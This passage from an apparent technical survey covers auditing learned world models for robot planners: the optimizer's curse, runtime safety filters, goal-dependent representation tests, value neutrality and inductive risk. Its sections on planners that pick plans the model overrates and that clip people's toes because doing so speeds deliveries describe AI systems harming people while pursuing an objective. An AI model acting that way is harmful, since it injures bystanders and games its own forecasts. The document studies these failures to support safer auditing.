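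The planner samples eight futures for each candidate plan, using the same random noise for every candidate. It scores each future with the asymmetric distance described earlier, which treats a fall as losing roughly the whole episode. The planner needs both the sampling and the asymmetric distance to do well. On four tasks, it succeeded 55.4% of the time with neither, 61.9% with sampling alone, 67.9% with the asymmetric distance alone and 88.9% with both.

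Another extension lets a plan branch on what the agent will observe. Suppose one of two doors is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while using a switch that reveals the open door takes 12, including the 2 extra steps for the switch. A planner that must commit to one sequence of actions gains nothing from the switch because it can't change its route based on what the switch reveals. Slowing down at a blind corner in the corridor similarly lets the agent see what is there before choosing its next action.

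The full method raised the average success rate over nine tasks from 45.4% to 66.8%, compared with the world model's published planner:

| Task | What can go wrong | Published planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a room | Agent falls through ice | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| Choosing between two doors | Agent falls through the floor at one | 39.0% | 83.5% |
| Moving between rooms | Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100% |
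| Finding the open door | One door is locked | 0% | 71.0% |
| Moving an arm, narrow hazard | Arm breaks | 60.5% | 92.0% |
| Moving an arm, wide hazard | Arm breaks | 57.0% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block | Block falls into a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| Pushing a block | Pusher falls into a pit | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Carrying a cube | Cube falls into a hole | 0% | 0.5% |

The method did poorly at manipulation, for reasons an auditor could find at earlier stages. The encoder's output barely changes when the cube moves, so more sampling can't show where the cube went. In the block-and-pit task, the planner looks only five steps ahead, so its predictions end before the benefit of the safe way round appears.

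The sampled futures also depend on recorded failures. The arm broke in 22% of the training episodes on the wide-hazard task, a rate that would be unacceptable for injuries to people. The planner also avoids falls only because a fallen agent can't reach the goal, so it wouldn't avoid crushing someone's toe when that didn't delay the parcel, even if the samples showed the injury.

### The plan that looks safest

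Even a model whose errors average out to zero can mislead a planner. Suppose 100 plans each carry a real risk of 10%, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of $N$ such estimates is on average

$$10\% - c_N \times 3\%, \qquad c_{100} \approx 2.5, \quad c_{1000} \approx 3.2$$

With 100 plans, the lowest risk estimate is about 2.5%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, but the real risk of that plan is still 10%.

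An auditor who tested random actions would find an average estimate of 10% and report no bias. Only about one random plan in 160 gets an estimate as low as 2.5%, so the auditor would have few chances to notice that such estimates are wrong, but the planner searches for them every time it plans. *SAFER* (2026), which covers planning for self-driving cars, identifies this as the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

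Errors that affect all plans equally don't cause the curse. If the model underestimates every risk by 3 percentage points, the ranking stays correct and a random audit finds the bias. The curse also weakens when plans differ greatly in their real risk. If some carry a 1% risk and others 50%, errors of 3 points rarely change which group the planner chooses from. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) makes the same distinction for planners that use visual world models. When prediction errors are large, the candidate with the best predicted score is usually the most overrated one, and a bigger search mostly improves the predicted score.

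A stronger planner doesn't always exploit the learned model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan with its actual return. All the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount, and a planner that combined gradients with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did. An auditor therefore has to measure exploitation for the planner in question.

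Standard held-out tests are a poor substitute for testing on the plans that a planner proposes. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied scoring functions learned from human or simulated preferences, which have the same problem as learned forecasts. One scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the true scores of the planner's proposals. Another scorer's correlation with the true scores was 0.08 on its labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

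The direct test is to run the planner with the number of candidates it will use in practice, carry out its chosen plans in a simulator, and compare the real harm with the forecast. Rescoring the chosen plan with fresh random draws takes less work but is only a partial check. If a planner relies on eight sampled futures, a plan with a 10% risk of harm has a 43% chance of showing none in all eight. Fresh draws would often reveal that risk, but not a mistake that the model makes in every draw.

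When harm does occur, Wang and colleagues distinguish several causes that look alike from outside. The model's forecast may have been too optimistic, leading the planner to choose a harmful plan. The planner may have treated a forecast as certain when the model had flagged it as unreliable, or it may have had an accurate forecast but scored plans without counting the hazard. A better predictor is needed only in the first case. Zhou and Zhang measured how often failures involved a plan with a high predicted value and a low real one. In a simulated kitchen, the share was 18.4% for the best of their five standard designs and 9.7% for a model trained to keep different outcomes apart, though that model also had outcome labels that the others lacked.

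*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) offers a certificate for deciding when to trust a world model for planning. It takes the planner's predicted improvement over each fixed action and subtracts an allowance for model error, which accounts for how far the planner departs from the behaviour in the training data. This directly addresses the planner's tendency to select actions that the model overrates, but it guards against injuries only if the utility function counts them.

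### Correcting for model error during use

A robot can also check its forecasts for the actions it actually takes while it operates. *When World Models Lie* compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the sensor readings that follow. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to override the planned action.

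The radius follows a simple rule. It is a quantile of past errors, chosen so that a fraction $\alpha_t$ of them would exceed it, and after every step

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if not. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. The method also caps the radius, so that the search doesn't wander off to states that make no physical sense.

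A common alternative is to train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In a simulation where a car entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, their predictions still matched but were all wrong, and the car crashed under the disagreement-based filter. The observed prediction error rose at once, and the new filter steered the car away. In 480 runs on a real robot arm that tosses a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the new filter also prevented many failures when camera images arrived late, twice as many as the best competing filter.

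The filter's caution sometimes kept a simulated arm from finishing its task of carrying a globe past a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its observations, more episodes ended with the vase upright but the task unfinished. The method's statistical guarantee covers how often prediction errors exceed the radius and doesn't guarantee safety. The method also adjusts only after an error, so if a robot's first bad forecast wrongly shows the foot unharmed, the correction comes after the injury, unless the initial radius was already wide enough to include it.

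## Comparing accuracy on goal-relevant and goal-irrelevant variables

A world model may forecast people badly because people are hard to forecast, or because its training goal did not require accurate forecasts of them. To tell these apart, an auditor can test whether the model is more accurate on variables that matter to its goal. If training for deliveries shaped what the model contains, it should predict the door's position better than the position of an equally visible foot. Training the same model for a goal that depends on the foot should then improve its predictions of the foot relative to those of the door.

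### Why a raw gap proves little

Suppose a model's forecasts have an $R^2$ of 0.90 for the door's position and 0.40 for the foot's position (all the corridor numbers in this section are invented). The goal is only one possible cause of the difference.

Size on screen also affects accuracy. A foot that covers 20 pixels of a 64 by 64 image makes up about 0.5% of it, so leaving the foot out barely raises the loss of a model trained to reconstruct images. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, point out that small objects contribute little to training losses and that models easily overlook them, even when the task is to manipulate them. Frequency matters too, because the door appears in every episode and a foot in only a few.

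The score also depends on how much a variable varies. With a typical error of 5 cm, a position that typically varies by 50 cm gets a score of $1 - 5^2/50^2 = 0.99$, but one that varies by 6 cm gets only $1 - 5^2/6^2 = 0.31$.

Dividing each score by its recovery reference removes much of this. If the references for these forecasts are 0.95 for the door and 0.42 for the foot, both forecasts reach about 95% of what is achievable, and the gap disappears. Variables with a reference close to zero are best left out, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the model's score. With a reference of 0.05, an error of 0.02 changes the result by 40 percentage points.

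A low share can still have causes other than the goal. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) describes a quantity that simple statistics of the input recovered with a score of 0.81, but that probes could not find anywhere in the trained models. Tracking it would have reduced the models' prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a training target for the quantity, one model retained it with a score of 0.78, and another retained it only when the target had ten times the weight.

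### Two goals and a difference of differences

A sounder test trains the same model for two goals, keeping the architecture, the size and the amount of training the same. Goal A is to reach the door. Goal B is to stop beside the person's foot, say to deliver slippers. Variable $a$ is the door's position and variable $b$ the foot's. The invented scores below are shares of the recovery references:

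| | $a$ (door) | $b$ (foot) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for goal A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trained for goal B | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

$$(0.90 - 0.50) - (0.60 - 0.85) = 0.65$$

If the foot were merely harder to predict, the scores might be 0.90 and 0.50 under both goals, and the interaction would be $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$. It would also be zero if the second model were worse all round, with scores of 0.80 and 0.40. In general, if each score is the sum of a term $q$ for the model's overall quality and a term $d$ for the variable's difficulty, everything cancels:

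$$\big[(q_A + d_a) - (q_A + d_b)\big] - \big[(q_B + d_a) - (q_B + d_b)\big] = 0$$

The cancellation fails if quality multiplies the scores instead of adding to them. If the first model scored 0.90 and 0.50, a second model that did half as well on everything would score 0.45 and 0.25. The interaction would be $0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$, although the goal favoured neither variable. Comparing ratios shows that the models differ only in overall quality, because 0.90/0.50 and 0.45/0.25 are both 1.8. A crossover like the one in the table is more convincing, because no overall difference in quality can make the score for the door fall while the score for the foot rises.

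The auditor should therefore report all four scores. They also show when a model is unsafe despite an interaction of zero. For example, a model that scores 0.90 for the door and 0.05 for the foot under both goals has an interaction of zero but will still run over feet.

An auditor needs several training runs for each goal. Vakalis trained 20 models with identical settings, close to the point where such models begin to retain a certain variable, and 9 retained it. Two of these models would differ in whether they retained the variable about $2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55 \approx 50\%$ of the time, so an auditor who trained one model per goal could easily mistake chance for an effect of the goal. For the same reason, each trained model counts as one data point, however many frames the auditor tests it on.

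### A goal also changes the data

A robot that collects its own training data collects different data under different goals. The delivery robot learns to drive down the middle of the corridor and spends little time near feet, while the slipper robot sees a foot close up in every episode. The slipper robot's model could predict feet better even if its training loss ignored the reward. When a model trains without rewards, as V-JEPA 2 does, a goal influences it mainly through the choice of data.

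To separate the effect of the training objective from that of data collection, the auditor can first train both models on one shared log, calculating each goal's reward from the same episodes, and then let each robot collect its own data. If the interaction is 0.25 with the shared log and 0.65 with separate data, the objective accounts for 0.25 and data collection adds 0.40. More recordings of feet would address the data collection effect but might do little about the effect of the objective.

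Auditors should test all the models on the same episodes, recorded under a policy that serves neither goal. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared models trained with and without rewards, they did this by recording episodes of random actions, which were meant to cover a wide range of states.

A model's accuracy can depend strongly on the behaviour that produced its data, as it does in MuZero. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout). From a sample of states, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. Models were also most accurate in evaluating the agent's policy from the same stage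 of training. In two of the three tasks, early models made large errors in evaluating the agent's later policies.

MuZero's planner normally concentrates its search on moves to which its policy assigns high probability. When the researchers removed this guidance and the learned value estimates, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked partly, but much less well than planning with the true rules. The guidance therefore also keeps the search in states where the model is more accurate.

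A delivery robot trained this way might be least accurate at predicting the outcomes of actions it seldom takes, such as waiting for someone to move their foot. But He and colleagues compared policies rather than variables, and their agents collected their own data, so we can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data in their results.

### Backgrounds, distractors and two rewards

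Researchers first studied irrelevant variables mostly through image backgrounds. In *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021) put a simulated agent in front of a background that changed at random at every step. They compared Dreamer, which reconstructs images, with their own method, temporal predictive coding, which favours information that the past helps to predict. Decoders trained on Dreamer's latent states could rebuild most of the image but not the agent. Decoders trained on the latent states from temporal predictive coding could rebuild the agent but not most of the image, and only that method learned the task.

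The evidence is a set of example pictures, without scores. Both methods used the same reward, so the difference came from the rest of the training objective. The background was unpredictable as well as irrelevant, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives no reason to discard irrelevant but predictable things, such as much of an ordinary video.

Later models have the same difficulty. Kim, Lanier and colleagues found that DreamerV3 failed on all six of their control tasks when videos replaced the plain backgrounds. They then had the model reconstruct only the parts of the image that a person had marked as relevant. On most tasks, this brought performance close to its level with plain backgrounds. The method did worse on the cheetah-running task, probably because they had marked the animal but not the ground it runs on. A designer who marked only the robot, the parcel and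 the door would likewise leave the foot out of the training target.

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) rendered the same simulated episodes twice, changing only the background, and measured which parts of the latent state changed. In a model of the same type as Dreamer 4, the change was spread almost evenly, with 44% and 46% of it in one half of the latent state on two tasks. After they re-encoded the latent state so that only one half was used to predict the reward, the other half contained 79% and 74% of the change.

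These percentages measure where the model stores a change, not how accurately it represents that change. Jha and colleagues did not test whether everything relevant to the reward ends up in the half that predicts reward. One could easily use their method in the corridor, though, by rendering each episode with and without the foot.

*PhyLatent* (2026) has the two-by-two layout of the proposed test, but with two training objectives instead of two goals. A linear probe on LeWorldModel scored 0.654 for the position and orientation of a robot arm's tip and 0.779 for those of an object. With the new objective, the scores were 0.982 and 0.789. The interaction is

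$$(0.982 - 0.789) - (0.654 - 0.779) = 0.318$$

The new objective uses physical quantities related to the probed ones as training targets, so an improvement is unsurprising. Without recovery references, it is unclear why the score for the object barely moved. If 0.80 were the highest score achievable from the images, both models would already be close to the limit.

Vakalis comes closest to a test with two goals. The images contain four slowly changing quantities and a much more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe recovers the four quantities from the images with a score of about 0.85, which serves as the reference. When the reward was a fixed combination of the four quantities, a model similar to DreamerV3 retained that combination with a score of 0.487, but all four quantities with a score of only 0.099, or 12% of the reference. When the reward depended on the distractor instead, the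 model retained the distractor with a score of 0.874. A third model, trained to predict all four quantities, scored 0.765 on them, or 90% of the reference.

What these models retained depended on both what they had to predict and how many different things they had to predict. Models trained to predict one, two, three or four independent combinations of variables retained the same number of directions, and giving a single combination more weight did not add a second direction. If this holds more generally, adding a single harm penalty to a delivery robot's reward might lead its model to retain one mixture of the foot's position, the robot's speed and the person's vulnerability, rather than each variable separately.

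In another environment, where the four quantities were clearly visible in every frame, reconstruction alone preserved all of them and the choice of reward made no difference. The choice of reward can therefore affect accuracy only for variables that the model's other training signals don't capture.

The scores for the combination and the distractor don't amount to the full comparison, because they fill only two of the four cells and the distractor was much easier to see than the quantities. Vakalis also used synthetic variables, and none of the studies described here made the comparison with variables about people or harms.

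### Extracting a model from a capable agent

For an agent without a separate world model, an auditor would have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned, and *General agents contain world models* proves when this is possible. The agent has to pursue goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

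$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the extraction procedure, the auditor gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. For example, the robot could first choose "at most $k$" or "more than $k$", then wait beside a person ten times, and succeed if the number of times the person leaves matches its choice. A capable agent picks the more likely option. As $k$ rises, its choice switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$", and the value of $k$ at which it switches reveals the probability that the person leaves.

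The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the robot hits a foot on 1% of passes. Even if the agent is optimal, goals with 101 steps allow an error of 1.4 percentage points, so the extracted model could show zero risk. Goals with about 200 steps are needed to rule that out.

The same work proves that no procedure can extract anything about the transition probabilities from short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. For example, it would choose driving over waiting whether their chances of success were 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%.

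In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment and that every state can be reached from every other. The second assumption excludes irreversible harm. If an agent is good only at deliveries, the theorem doesn't apply to what it has learned about a foot, because it has never had to pursue a goal that depends on one. Even when its conditions are met, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

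### One transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that nobody should expect an agent to be reliable at every goal. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses actions based only on the current state, for any failure rate $\delta$ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, at which it does worse than $\delta$ allows. They therefore certify individual transitions, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition.

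Suppose a person leaves with a probability of 20% each time the robot waits, and the robot waits ten times. The auditor asks whether the agent would rather aim for exactly 0 departures or exactly 1, then 1 or 2, and so on. Two departures are the likeliest outcome, so an ideal agent prefers 1 to 0 and 2 to 1, but not 3 to 2. This places the probability between 2/11 and 3/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 23%. For an agent with a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, the error is at most

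$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

If an event has a probability of 1% and the agent has a failure rate of 5% on goals of 100 steps, this bound allows an error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 under the earlier bound.

The method could also be used to compare accuracy in agents without a separate world model. An auditor could estimate the probability of one transition that affects deliveries, such as a person clearing the way, and one that doesn't, such as a wheel going over a foot, and compare the errors. Only the agent's first choice matters, so the test doesn't require injuring anyone. But the agent would have to accept goals like "hit the foot exactly three times in ten", which a robot trained only for deliveries can't do. Lu and colleagues' algorithm also certifies a transition only after checking the result against the true probability, which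 the auditor would have to know already, perhaps from a simulator. Like the earlier theorem, it assumes the agent can always get back to any state.

### Variables that affect the utility

An earlier theorem explicitly separates relevant from irrelevant variables. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with one fixed utility function that has to make good decisions after many changes to its environment. They prove that, in almost all environments, the agent's optimal decisions under these changes determine the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that affect the utility, directly or through other variables. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

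The proof again uses switching points, found by mixing different changes to the environment in varying proportions until the best decision changes. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but not its average. Changing such a variable never changes the best decision, so nothing about it can be inferred from the decisions. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents that act on the world.

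If it does extend, a delivery robot that copes with every kind of corridor must have learned how people block the way, because that affects when parcels arrive, but it need not have learned anything about a foot that doesn't slow it down. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the variables it contains. The robot's knowledge could therefore serve other goals that depend on the same variables, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it could serve the goal of keeping people's feet safe.

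## What an audit can show about value neutrality

A company that wants to reuse the delivery robot's world model for other jobs might ask an auditor to certify it as value-neutral. The evidence the auditor needs depends on which kind of neutrality the company means. It could mean that the model keeps variables its current goal doesn't need (coverage), that it predicts without leaning towards rewarded outcomes (forecasts), or that it groups things without presupposing a value judgement (categories).

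### Coverage

An auditor can refute the claim that a model covers everything by finding one variable that it has lost. In the maze with the movable block, for example, moving the block barely changed the planner's latent state, even when the move made a safe action hazardous. This is stronger evidence than a low probe score alone.

No number of passes can establish value neutrality. An auditor who finds that a model represents all 60 variables on a list still doesn't know whether it represents variables that aren't on the list. Random sampling would help if there were a complete list to sample from. If the model lacked 5% of the variables on that list, the chance of 60 passes in a row would be only $0.95^{60} \approx 5\%$. But nobody has a complete list of the variables that could matter, and auditors list what people have already thought of. Uber's designers didn't include crossing mid-block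 among the goals their system could assign to pedestrians, and an audit list by the same designers might well have omitted it too.

A world model's latent state has limited capacity, so it can't represent every fact about its environment. For example, a latent state of 16 tokens, each of which can be one of 512 kinds, has at most $512^{16} = 2^{144}$ possible values, so it can't distinguish all $2^{145}$ combinations of 145 independent yes-or-no facts. A latent state made of decimal numbers can have more possible values, but still a finite number, because computers store decimal numbers with limited precision.

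*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) treats omission as good design. The paper studies world models that serve as test environments for AI agents, and points out that a simulation for a simple robot doesn't need quantum physics or places the robot can't reach. It only needs to give the right probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. Many models do this equally well. Some need little memory, while others are easier to interpret or can run backwards to trace the cause of a bad outcome, and no model is best in every respect. The designer still has to decide what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes include the delivery reward but not the force on a person's foot, a model that omits the force can count as equivalent to one that includes it.

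Defenders of neutral world models can reply that a model doesn't need to cover everything. They can name a set of goals and claim that the model serves all of them, and an auditor can test that claim. Naming more goals makes the claim stronger, because fewer models are value equivalent for a larger set.

A finite test can even cover infinitely many goals. Suppose each goal $g$ gives a plan $a$ a cost that is a weighted sum of $K$ measurable outcomes $f_k$, such as delivery time and injury:

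$$C_g(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{g,k}\,\mathbb{E}[f_k \mid a]$$

If the model's forecast of each outcome is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the truth for every plan, its error in the total cost is at most $B_g = \sum_k |w_{g,k}|\,\varepsilon_k$. The planner may underestimate the total cost of the plan it picks by up to $B_g$ and overestimate that of the best plan by up to the same amount, so the plan it picks has a total cost at most $2B_g$ above that of the best plan. Testing $K$ forecasts therefore gives a guarantee for every set of weights.

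The guarantee is more useful for some goals than for others. Suppose the forecasts are accurate to 1 second for delivery time and to 2 percentage points for injury probability. For a goal that counts an injury as a 10-second delay, the planner's choice is within $2(1 + 0.2) = 2.4$ seconds of the best plan. For a goal that counts an injury as a 10,000-second delay, the bound is $2(1 + 200) = 402$ seconds, which is useless for choosing a route down a corridor. The same model can therefore be accurate enough for a goal that gives injuries little weight but not for one that gives them a lot. The guarantee also doesn't cover goals that depend on something outside the listed outcomes.

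To find out whether training favoured one goal in the set over another, the auditor can use the difference of differences described earlier.

### Forecasts that lean towards the reward

An auditor can look for bias by comparing forecasts with outcomes and recording the direction of each error. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that people will step aside in 85% of staged trials, but they do so in only 70%. This error makes deliveries look easier than they are, but the reward may not be the cause. To check, the auditor can train a second copy of the model on the same recordings for a goal that benefits when people stay put, such as handing them leaflets. If this copy predicts 55%, the errors change with the reward, which is strong evidence against neutrality. If it also predicts 85%, the cause is probably something the two copies share, such as the recordings.

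Errors that stay the same when the reward changes, across many outcomes and repeated training runs, would be evidence of neutrality. The test should include situations where the average outcome is bad for deliveries. A model that has learned little about people will predict something close to the average everywhere. Its predictions will look optimistic where people are unusually slow to move and pessimistic where they are unusually quick, whereas the predictions of a model biased towards the reward would be optimistic in both cases.

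Gaps in the data can produce the same errors as a bias caused by the reward. Suppose a robot would hit someone on 2% of its passes if left alone, but a human supervisor takes over in time in three quarters of those cases. If the log doesn't mark the takeovers, it shows collisions on only 0.5% of passes. A model that fits the log perfectly will then predict a quarter of the unsupervised risk, even if its training involved no reward. Testing the model under different rewards would correctly show that the reward didn't cause the error, but the robot would be just as dangerous as if it had.

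Sometimes collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which of two forecasts is right, however much is collected. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Their two models agree on how often patients recover under each treatment and on how recovery is associated with blood pressure. They then ask what each model predicts if every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one level.

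| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Model 2 fits the data exactly as well as model 1. If the hospital earned more from treatment 0, model 2 would look biased in the hospital's favor, but a learner without that bias could arrive at either model. Only data on patients who take both drugs can show which model is right.

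In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, training never depends on what happens after someone acts on a prediction. An auditor can use training records to check whether developers followed that rule. Following it would rule out one source of bias that forecast tests might miss, but it wouldn't fix a log that leaves out the supervisor's takeovers.

### Values in the auditor's own labels

Philosophers of science have long debated whether categories can be free of value judgements. Much of the debate concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious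 a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as scientists, not only as citizens.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Someone can have a child vaccinated against polio, for example, without accepting as certain that the vaccine is safe. This division of labour is attractive for robots. A 3% chance that a foot is in the way might be acceptable in a warehouse where everyone wears steel toecaps, but not in a nursery. By reporting "3%" instead of "clear", an auditor lets the people responsible for each place decide whether the risk is acceptable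 there, rather than deciding for them.

Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, answers that scientists can make their uncertainty explicit and weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who can't defend "3%" may be able to defend "between 1% and 10%", or a conditional claim such as "if this assumption holds, then...". Betz bases this approach on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors on reporting uncertainty.

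Critics doubt that this removes the value judgement. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to translate scientific claims for its readers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must report, and so revives his conclusion for those who advise policymakers. An auditor who may report only "pass" or "fail" faces an extreme form of the same difficulty.

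Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also risk error long before they report anything, in choices that the users of their results never see. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists classified the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. The pathologists had to classify each doubtful slide one way or the other. Treating every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and can lead to lax regulation, while treating every one as cancer can impose needless costs on industry.

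An auditor's labels involve the same choice. In some frames, a parcel half hides a dark shape that may be a shoe. If annotators label all such shapes as floor, a model that misses shoes will score better than it should. Annotators may also guess the model's output without seeing it, for example when the robot in the video swerves. Douglas notes a similar problem with the pathologists, who couldn't be fully blind to the dose because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed signs of acute poisoning.

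The size of a test also determines which errors are likely. Douglas points out that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a 1% rise in cancer. If a robot hits someone on 1% of passes, 50 staged passes will produce no collisions 61% of the time. More trials reduce the risk of wrongly passing the robot, but somebody has to decide how much that reduction is worth.

Thresholds express a value judgement as a number. Let $p$ be the probability that a foot is in the way, $C_h$ the cost of hitting it and $C_s$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better when $p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_s$, or equivalently when

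$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}$$

A 10% threshold for stopping is right if hitting a foot is 9 times as bad as a needless stop, and a 1% threshold is right if hitting a foot is 99 times as bad. An auditor who uses the manufacturer's threshold therefore also accepts the manufacturer's judgment of how much worse it is to hit a foot than to stop needlessly.

Betz's strategy can make most of these judgements visible. The auditor can publish the raw measurements, the number of annotators who disagreed about each frame, and the error rates at every threshold. A conditional finding, such as "if any contact above 50 newtons counts as harm, the model misses 4% of harms", doesn't commit the auditor to that definition. But someone still had to judge what to measure, for example force rather than how frightened the person was.

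The auditor can test whether a model's categories favour one definition of harm by writing down several rival definitions and probing for each. One might count any contact, another only contact that causes injury, and a third only contact that leaves the person worse off than a stated default. If probes recover the labels for all of them about as well as their recovery references allow, the user isn't restricted to one of them. If the model separates bruises from fractures but doesn't distinguish a brush against a sleeve from no contact, its categories favour people who don't mind the brush. As with coverage, a good result applies only to the definitions on the list.

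### From representing harm to being safe

Even if a model passes every test for harm, so that its latent state contains injuries and its forecasts respond to them correctly, a planner can use it in very different ways. In the example below, the planner picks the route that minimizes the time in seconds plus a weight $\lambda$ times the predicted injury on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Route | Time | Predicted injury | Cost if $\lambda = 10$ | Cost if $\lambda = 0$ | Cost if $\lambda = -10$ |
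|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing wide | 12 | 0 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Clip the toe | 10 | 0.3 | 13 | **10** | 7 |
| Drive into the ankle | 13 | 0.9 | 22 | 13 | **4** |

The world model and its forecasts are the same in all three cost columns. A positive weight on injury makes the planner avoid it, a weight of zero makes the planner ignore it, and a negative weight makes the planner seek it out. More accurate forecasts would help a planner that injures people on purpose as much as one that protects them.

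A planner can also use harm as a means even when the cost contains no negative weight. If people leave the corridor sooner after the robot clips their toes, and the cost includes only delivery time, a planner with an accurate model can find that clipping toes lowers the cost.

A world model can represent harm without being safe. Evidence that the model is value-neutral doesn't strengthen the case for its safety, because a neutral model is just as useful for harmful goals as for any others. The tests are still worth running because a failure is evidence of danger, but a pass shows only that the planner has the information it needs.

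### Finding human concepts in the model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that developers could train a capable world model, find in it the concepts they care about, and build a separate agent that aims at those concepts. The plan needs the separate agent because, as Ruthenis accepts, a model that has a concept doesn't necessarily aim at it.

The argument that a learned world model will contain the relevant concepts rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and not on who is summarising it. Any capable learner should then arrive at a concept like "tree". Ruthenis adds that many parts of an AI system have to use the same world model, which favours a consistent format, and that someone who deciphered this format could read the whole model at once. Goals and habits are under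 no such pressure, so they should be harder to read.

Ruthenis also gives some evidence against a single, well-organised model. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the topic was Rome. By Ruthenis's own account, a system needs only the information that bears on its decisions. An AI that drives a car would learn about heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility, but not about planes. A delivery robot would likewise not learn about a foot that doesn't slow it down, so the argument works best for models that have to support a wide range of tasks.

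A harder objection is that the model's concepts may not match ours. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values concern things in our own models of the world, most of which we infer instead of observing directly. We care whether people are happy, including people we will never meet, and not just whether they look happy. Some of these things may not exist. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, nothing in an accurate world model will correspond to it. The problem is to find which parts of the world, or of another model, correspond to the things people value, and even to define what "correspond" means.

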